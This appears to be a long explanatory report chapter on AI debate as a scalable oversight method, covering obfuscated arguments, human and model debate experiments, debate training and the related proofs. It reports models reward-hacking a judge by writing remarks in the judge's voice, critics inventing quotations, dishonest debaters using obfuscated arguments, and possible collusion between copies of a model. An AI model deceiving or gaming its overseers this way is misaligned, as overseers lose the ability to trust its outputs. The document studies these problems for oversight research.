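Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by whatever means seemed likely to work. Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises as the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

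The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Doing somewhat better with a debate than without one was not enough. A model trained to win debates will look for any tactic that works, so honesty needs a systematic advantage.

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to hurry, but debates were still unreliable when the researchers switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem. So the researchers stopped collecting statistics. Instead, they held debates among themselves, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to block them and tried again.

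One trick was to evade questions. When the honest debater asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, the liar claimed not to understand it and asked a new question in return. The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each side made a few short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

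The new structure made it easier to exploit ambiguity, because debaters now had only 250 characters for a whole argument. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The liar could pick whichever meaning suited the latest objection, and the honest debater had little room to explain the switch.

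The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which would not know how the argument had developed since. The copy had to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself, and the honest debater could show the judge either result. This is simple with a model but impossible with a person, so the team approximated it by replaying part of the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which complexity theorists believe is a larger class.

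Other fixes dealt with smaller problems. Liars could keep a debate on irrelevant side issues forever, so the rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was would regain those points by winning, while a liar attacking a sound argument would keep losing points. Liars could also gain by exaggerating. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who gives it 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. The team therefore adopted a scoring rule that penalized confident mistakes so heavily that exaggerating lowered a debater's score on average.

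### The tactic they could not stop

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem that none of these rules solved. They called it the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's false count was wrong, but only because Irving and colleagues assumed unlimited computing power. If Bob can only estimate large counts, he has to guess which half to dispute, and after a few wrong guesses he will be arguing against a true claim.

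Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number N is prime. N is the product of two primes, and both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The liar argues that N is prime. If N had factors, the smallest would lie between 2 and the square root of N, so the liar divides that range into 100 stretches and claims, in 100 separate steps, that each stretch contains no factor. Exactly one step is false. Neither debater has searched any of the stretches. Searching one takes a day, and the judge has one day.

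If the judge picks a step at random and checks it, there is a 1% chance of finding the false one. Usually the step turns out to be true, and the judge learns almost nothing. Suppose that, before any checks, an argument of this kind is as likely to be sound as to contain one bad step. If the judge has checked k different steps and found them all to be true, the chance that the argument is sound is

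P(sound) = 1 / (1 + (1 − k/100)) = 100 / (200 − k)

One check raises the judge's confidence from 50% to 50.3%, and ten raise it to 52.6%. To get above 90%, the judge has to check 89 of the 100 steps, which leaves little reason to have debaters.

Debate was supposed to spare the judge from checking every step of an argument, because the opponent would point to the bad one. But the liar can argue that an expert opponent should be able to show any flaw, and the honest debater can only answer that there must be one somewhere. If the rules require the honest debater to name a step, the guess will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the judge will check a true claim and side with the liar.

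Telling judges to distrust any long argument that the opponent says contains a hidden flaw would not solve the problem, because a liar could say the same about an honest argument with 100 steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one expert vouches for and the other doubts, and almost every step that anyone checks is true.

A judge might see through the argument about N, because finding a factor is plainly harder than checking a short proof that factors exist. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through a similar example of theirs too. They were more worried about physics, where they found they could build such arguments for every problem they had been studying. To defend a false answer F, the liar needs a supporting claim A that has about an even chance of being true if F is wrong. The liar asserts "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second statement is false;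 otherwise the first one is. The liar can defend each statement in the same way, with a new claim each time. Seven rounds produce 128 statements, of which exactly one is false, and the liar doesn't know which.

Barnes had already run into a similar problem by accident, while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one would reach further, and she couldn't find the mistake.

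Experts may well sense that an argument like this is suspicious, but their suspicion often comes from having worked through many similar problems, and a layperson has no way to check it. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in April 2021 that a roundabout argument in mechanics might look fishy to her, but that in quantum physics she would have "no idea" what a reasonable one looks like. Length is also an unreliable warning sign, because the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up already had about 30 claims each when they were less than half written out.

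Some large arguments are still safe to trust. If a false argument had to contain ten bad steps out of 100, checking 20 at random would expose at least one about 90% of the time. Debaters can also write out their whole case in advance for the other side to search, if it is short enough. Outside these cases, most of the theoretical benefit of having an opponent disappears. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters of ordinary computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is roughly the set of questions that one advocate can settle by giving the judge a written proof, which the judge checks using coin tosses. It is close to NP, the class that the judge in the original theory could reach without an opponent.

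### How much the experiments had shown

Barnes called the work on obfuscated arguments "really not very solid". She told Filan that the team had invented a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and decided that people could get good at making them. They had not shown experimentally that judges can't tell such arguments from honest ones. She hoped that someone else would test this, although she thought it would prove little if people failed to produce good obfuscated arguments, since models trained to debate might be better at it.

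Barnes, who had stopped working on debate, explained that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train models with it. They had studied it because it was easier to think about and test than amplification and had basically the same limitations. They took finding a deep problem as a reason to look for something new, and turned to Christiano's later proposal, imitative generalisation. According to Barnes, Irving was more inclined to think developers would use something like debate.

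Irving has since described the experiments in firmer terms. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that produces a podcast, that one of the winning strategies was to make a complicated false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw, and that this was where the team got stuck. Barnes's more cautious account is the better guide to what the experiments established, since she ran them and gave her account within months of the report. Even without the experiments, the argument about N shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can lose. Nobody had measured how often such arguments are available on questions that matter, or whether models would learn to use them.

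### Why amplification and AI feedback have the same problem

Irving told 80,000 Hours that any scalable oversight method could run into obfuscated arguments if developers pushed it far enough beyond what people can supervise. His examples were amplification and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge outputs against written principles.

Amplification can produce a wrong answer even if no copy of the model lies. Suppose the overseer H wants to know whether N is prime and gives each of 100 copies a range of possible factors to check. No copy has time to search its whole range, so each gives its best guess, which is that the range contains no factor. H combines the answers and concludes that N is prime, and the developers train the model to say so. If H asked the copies how confident they were, each would say 99%. But a copy might say the same about a step in a sound argument,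 so H would still have to work through the whole tree of subquestions to find out whether any were too hard for the copies that answered them.

AI feedback replaces a person's judgments in training with a model's, but Irving worries that a model may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence that refutes it. If a model reads a 100-step argument for a false answer and can't find the bad step, it rates the answer highly, and training makes such answers more common. Written principles don't help, because a model applying a rule such as "prefer the more accurate answer" can still pick the wrong one.

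Irving said there was "a pretty good shot" of this happening, not that it was certain. He also said there was still no good solution, although researchers have proposed new debate rules meant to avoid the problem under extra assumptions. He thought researchers could learn little about it from experiments on current models, because the models' back-and-forth arguments lose accuracy after a few turns, long before they could become as complicated as the ones that defeated Barnes's debaters. Irving invented debate and worked with Barnes on the early experiments, yet he said he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years ago.

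### Short stories against the clock

The 2022 experiments used a much simpler form of debate, and the results were negative for different reasons. A group at New York University tested whether people could answer hard questions about a roughly 5,000-word story without taking the 20 minutes or so needed to read it. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests based mostly on science fiction.

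Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers read the stories and argued for either a right or a wrong answer. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if the answer was wrong. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could always search the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

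Judges did better with the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help. On about half of the questions, hurried readers had fallen for the wrong answer and careful readers had found it the most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the remaining questions, they also did slightly worse with both than with quotations alone. In pilot tests, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. About a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments.

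Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so the group next added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges, the better half of a pool of 32 freelancers, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% after also reading the arguments and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. They were wrong about 17% of the time without the arguments and just over 20% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the group changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges chose the wrong answer about equally often with and without arguments.

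*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) reports that people with no time limit answer these questions correctly about 90% of the time, so debate had room to help. The arguments closed none of the gap between hurried readers and those with no time limit, which is fair evidence that giving a hurried reader two opposing cases doesn't help on this sort of question. It is much weaker evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because the judges couldn't ask questions, the writers couldn't answer a rebuttal, and nobody had trained the debaters by having them play thousands of rounds against each other. With only 16 judges, the second experiment could also have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. The results don't add to the case about obfuscated arguments either, because an argument with 100 steps doesn't fit into 500 characters.

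The stories themselves may have been much of the problem. Commenting on Bowman's post, Barnes said she had also tried debates about short stories and didn't expect them to work reliably. When people think a passage hints at something, they often can't say which words gave them the idea. The evidence may also be spread across ten quotations that are each unconvincing alone, much as it was in Ought's film reviews. Christiano was more hopeful and strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle the questions. He wrote that if they couldn't, it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. One round of rebuttals hardly tests that prediction, since he thought the debates might have to become quite complicated.

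Bowman, who led the group, called the first result a "very slight update" towards thinking debate is hard to use in practice. After the second, he said the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with such tight limits on time and discussion.

### Was the reaction justified?

Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment work at OpenAI, thought people had overreacted to obfuscated arguments. He wrote in an online discussion in 2023 that there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, above all alignment research. He planned to use scalable oversight, along with other methods, to help align models of roughly human ability, and have those models do the research.

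He had a more ordinary explanation for the lack of new work on debate. Researchers had little interest in more toy tasks or experiments using only people, and language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. He said many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate and were running early experiments, but rarely posted about them on the forums where the subject had once been popular. Anthropic (2023) published an update on its own debate research that November, so the apparent slowdown was at least partly a lack of publications.

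Leike's claim about expectations is only partly right. Nobody had a proof that covered debaters with limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues had presented their theorem as an analogy. But the founders had high hopes. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had hoped to verify anything a model knew, as long as there was an argument for it, of any length, that people could follow step by step. Leike's own 2018 paper had treated any method that would not work on broadly superhuman systems as a stopgap. People who had shared those hopes had good reason to revise them.

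He was more convincing about the tasks needed first. Much alignment research consists of code and experiments, where a model that finds a mistake can usually point to it. If there is a security hole on line 14,000, the judge only has to look at line 14,000. But the case that a new model is safe to release may rest on hundreds of claims about its training, its test results and the systems that monitor it, and a mistake in any one could make the conclusion false. A developer could use debate for the code long before trusting it with the decision to release a model, but would need some way to tell when an argument had become too long for the method, which is hard because an obfuscated argument looks normal to the judge.

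## What have experiments and proofs since 2023 shown about debate?

Researchers began testing debate in earnest again in 2023, because language models had learned to argue in ordinary prose and experimenters had found a simple way to put a judge at a disadvantage, by showing a text only to the debaters. Debate helped judges in most of these experiments. It helped less, and less reliably, when judges could see everything the debaters saw but were worse at reasoning about it. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained a capable model with debate and found that this kept the model from learning to fool its judge, as long as the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

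### Hiding the story from the judge

In the 2022 experiments at New York University, judges could search the story that a question was about. A year later, another team there took stories from the same collection but gave them only to the debaters (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). The judge chose between two answers using what the debaters wrote and short quotations, which software had checked against the text. Judges had little other information, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

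The team also introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert. Consultancy imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right to someone who can't tell whether it is right.

Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, served as debaters, consultants and judges. A round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of the average story. Judges asked questions and decided when to stop, and each extra round lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

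The judges' mistakes suggested that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow as debaters became more skilled. In debates, 46% of wrong verdicts came from the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In consultancies, 52% came from the consultant keeping relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving.

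A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear effect with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the whole story to score at least 89%, so debate nearly made up for not having read it. With a language model as judge, the three figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

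Training a system against a judge tends to make it more persuasive, so it matters how persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater defending the right answer gained more from the extra skill than the debater defending the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) pointed out that this second finding is weakened by the choice of judge, a model that believed the consultant about 90% of the time and so was unusually easy to fool.

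In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge. They also trained the debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues had only selected among the debaters' arguments. Judges again became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but training consultants to persuade had no such benefit.

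### When the judge can see everything

Two debaters with opposite aims are good at finding the relevant quotations for a judge who hasn't read a story. But a person overseeing a very capable system may have all the information and still be unable to follow it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested a situation closer to this, in which weaker language models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images.

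*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's gains over consultancy as smaller than in the hidden-story experiments. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly. Michael told his audience that the lack of positive results on tests of science and general knowledge was "a little bit disappointing".

So part of debate's earlier success probably came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because half the consultants had to defend an answer they could tell was wrong, whereas an ordinary AI assistant mostly argues for the answer it reached itself. Some later experiments use "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses what to argue for.

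People may still gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a consultant left it at about 50%. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

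These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and verdicts that are wrong four times in ten are too unreliable to train a model on. The debates were short, with three turns of up to 100 words a side. Model judges were much more accurate to begin with and gained little. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

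| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could not see | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | The story | 76% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Nothing | 58% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing | 79% | 77% |

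The questions differ in difficulty, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

A separate technique, also called debate, has no judge in its basic form. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Most of the technique's benefit comes from taking a majority vote over the copies' first answers, according to the review of earlier work in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026).

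### Can a debate produce a reliable reward?

If developers use debate for training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so it has to reflect whether an answer is right. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether it does on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a program to solve a programming problem and argues that it works. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why, perhaps by giving an input on which the program fails. The weaker model reads the problem, the program and the arguments, then judges whether the program is correct. The comparison condition, an open consultancy, has no critic.

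The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly, even if most of the answers are right.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 when a critic joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
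| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for a bad answer learns to produce more like it, while a model whose good answer is rejected misses a reward.

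Elasky and colleagues traced the split to two conditions that both held in the successful pairings and both failed in the others. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the stronger model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in a consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised who had said what.

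Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers' account has changed. The May paper found that a judge's raw ability did not predict whether debate would help. By June, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues had added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The two accounts may be compatible, because a judge that is too weak may also be one that doesn't check. But a developer would want to know whether to test a judge for capability or for checking.

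The experiment is also weaker evidence about debate than its results suggest. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique produced the whole benefit. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the exchange was closer to peer review than to a contest. The researchers only measured the verdicts and didn't train a model on them, so nobody tried to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

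### Training a model with debate

Those mistakes matter most in training, because a model that practises against a fixed judge for long enough will find whatever errors the judge makes consistently. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent, which learns moves that work against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported the most serious test so far of whether debate prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The researchers knew the right answers, but in the two set-ups with a judge they used them only to measure progress. They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

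- **AI feedback alone.** The model writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes.
- **Debate.** A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model learns from both roles.
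- **Verifiable reward.** A program compares the final answer with the known one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

With AI feedback alone, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising because the model had learned to hack its judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge. Other solutions asserted steps with great authority or declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

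With debate, the judge stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start for much longer. The solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. At their best, the three versions solved 72.6%, 74.7% and 77.3% of problems they had not trained on. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between weak and full supervision that a method closes:

PGR = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

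A gain of two percentage points is small, and the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more valuable result is that accuracy did not fall. For the report about quantitative easing, a developer using AI feedback alone would have no answer key to show when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

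Some of that stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly might take longer to find its judge's weaknesses. Slower training wouldn't readily explain debate's higher peak, but it makes the curves less reliable as a comparison over time than they appear.

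### The critic hacked the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to believe, and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless somebody restricts them.

Even with the limit, many critiques were poor. Some identified steps that the solver really had skipped, but others quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers instructed the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and by the end it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented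 quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who makes the best case available whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer, so the solver only needs to learn to give answers that survive the critic's attacks.

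This is a sensible way to use debate, but it gives up the founders' hope that honesty would be the best strategy for both sides. The word limit may also be too short for some criticisms. If a report uses the wrong comparison period in chapter three, and this matters because of an assumption in chapter six, a critic might need more than 150 words to explain the problem to someone who hasn't noticed either.

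The judge seems to have been the main bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues' critic became fairly good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained it directly on the right answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right answer. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

Adding a third turn for the solver's rebuttal helped with the handicapped judge but not with the normal one. The handicapped judge stayed more accurate than it had with two turns, and the model ended up solving nearly as many problems as it had with the normal judge and two turns. This partly supports the original idea that debaters can make up for a judge's limits, although the solver's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

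Kenton and colleagues ran one direct test of bad intentions, in which they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about its usual accuracy. They rightly call this a relatively mild test, because a model that is merely told to misbehave has no goal of its own that would lead it to continue. A model that had learned to mislead people in pursuit of its own goals would be harder to correct.

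### Does the critic need training?

The case for debate as a training method depends partly on the two sides improving together. If a fixed critic works just as well, developers could avoid much of the expense and instability of training two players.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side picked the best of a smaller number of attempts, usually ten. Picking the solutions that a judge rated highest sometimes lowered accuracy, as in DeepMind's baseline. Adding a critic largely fixed this on programming problems and formal proofs, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic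 puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

DeepMind's preliminary results suggest the opposite. Debates with a fixed critic did no better than AI feedback alone, and the researchers concluded that training the critic alongside the solver was essential. The difference might come from the methods. Picking the best of ten attempts finds what persuades the judge on one problem, while training can find a trick that works on all of them, such as writing remarks in the judge's voice. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because the gap between rewards on practised and new problems was smaller when a judge gave the rewards than when an answer key did. A fixed critic could not adapt to such a trick. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limit of its method, and says that its sample is too small to rule out a modest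 benefit from a better critic.

Kenton and colleagues describe a less reassuring result from another group, which trained smaller models with debate at about the same time. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Both projects' results show that debate can improve the answers that developers want to keep, but they differ on whether it protects the judge. DeepMind's word limits may explain some of this difference.

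All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, because researchers needed them to measure accuracy. Debate is meant for fuzzy tasks, which lack such answers. A persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to spot in a policy report than in a proof. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on fuzzy tasks by treating a stronger model's judgments as correct. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to the stronger model, but not whether the stronger model is right.

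### What the proofs cover

The 2018 theorem assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since tried to remove that assumption in two results.

Doubly-efficient debate (2023) starts from a question that a person could settle by a long procedure made up of small steps. In its simplest form, the debate works like this:

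1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries it out too, and points to the first step where Alice's result is wrong.
3. The judge checks that one step.

Bob can always find a mistake in Alice's record if there is one, and has nothing to point to otherwise. The honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the procedure itself, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more. The method is called "doubly" efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. More elaborate versions cover procedures that involve chance, for example because people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

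The proof assumes that the honest debater can carry out the entire procedure. This assumption fails for the obfuscated argument about the large number N, because neither side has searched the ranges. The proof also assumes that a procedure exists. For quantitative easing, somebody would have to specify a series of small judgments that together decide whether the policy worked, which is close to assuming that factored cognition is true.

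Prover–estimator debate (2025) deals with arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe its steps:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the claim whose probability looks most mistaken, and the debate continues with that claim.
4. When a claim is simple enough, the judge checks it. The prover gains if the estimator's probabilities were inaccurate.

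An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw in an argument can reject the conclusion without locating the flaw. If one of 100 steps is probably false, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being true and still reject the conclusion, which requires all 100 to be true. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't find an estimate to exploit.

But the estimator could treat a sound argument in the same way. If all 100 steps are true, the prover can only complain that each 99% should have been 100%, and an error that small is hard to penalize. The proof therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A case for quantitative easing that rests on several independent studies might be stable, because some doubt about each study would not weaken it much,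 but an argument with 100 indispensable steps is not. If the argument is stable and the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover, an honest prover can expect to gain from the debate and a dishonest one to lose.

Nobody has shown that training produces players like these. Guan and Hou tried it with a one-billion-parameter language model and the same collection of stories as the earlier experiments. The prover and estimator settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what training finds, and they deny that the model's size alone explains the failure. They may be right about the mismatch, but a model this small is a poor test of it. Even before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

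Both proofs also apply only if the debaters are trying to win. Two copies of a model that wanted to deceive people could agree that one would lose on purpose whenever that suited them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore recommend starting debate training while a model is still well behaved enough not to collude. They don't propose debate as a way to control a model that is already misaligned.

Irving helped write both proofs but does not think they settle whether debate works at scale. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he told 80,000 Hours in 2026, adding that it was not yet possible to prove that they would, even in a simplified model of a superintelligent system. Neither theorem applies to DeepMind's trained critics, because they criticize a whole solution and never narrow the dispute to a claim the judge can check. The longest debates in DeepMind's training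 runs had three turns. Longer ones would match the theorems more closely, but models lose accuracy after a few turns, as Irving has pointed out.

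## Which oversight methods are used to train deployed models?

Developers train current models on a mixture of human ratings, AI judgments and automatic checks such as test suites. The AI judgments, which follow written principles or checklists, are closest to the scalable oversight agenda. Developers use only parts of recursive reward modelling and have mostly avoided rewarding individual steps of reasoning. No leading developer has reported training a deployed model by debate or amplification.

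Companies once published far more about how they train their models. OpenAI explained its 2022 method in a paper of almost 70 pages, which covered how many people it hired and what it told them to look for. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, has only a few short paragraphs on training. OpenAI writes that Astra learned to reason through reinforcement learning and worked through many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models' behaviour, but says little about what produced the rewards. Outsiders can often tell from the public record that a company uses a method on its newest models, but they have to infer how and how much it is used.

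### Human ratings

RLHF is the best documented of the methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts. The contractors ranked the answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
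3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what its raters saw, so the third step includes a penalty for straying. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model's reward is

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here R is the reward model's score, π is the chance that the model now gives this answer, and π₀ is the chance that it would have given it before the third step. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6 times β. The developers choose β, and the smaller it is, the further training can move the model from its starting point toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

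Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Raters' preferences are fairly close to users' needs for everyday requests, so this was a real success. The result is much weaker evidence about work that raters can't check, such as the report on quantitative easing.

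Developers still use human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that the company pays workers for "preference selection", or choosing between a model's answers. Its September card for the next version repeats the statement. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes a reward that comes from both a reward model trained on human preferences and a "critic", a model that grades answers against set rubrics. None of these documents gives the share of training that depends on people.

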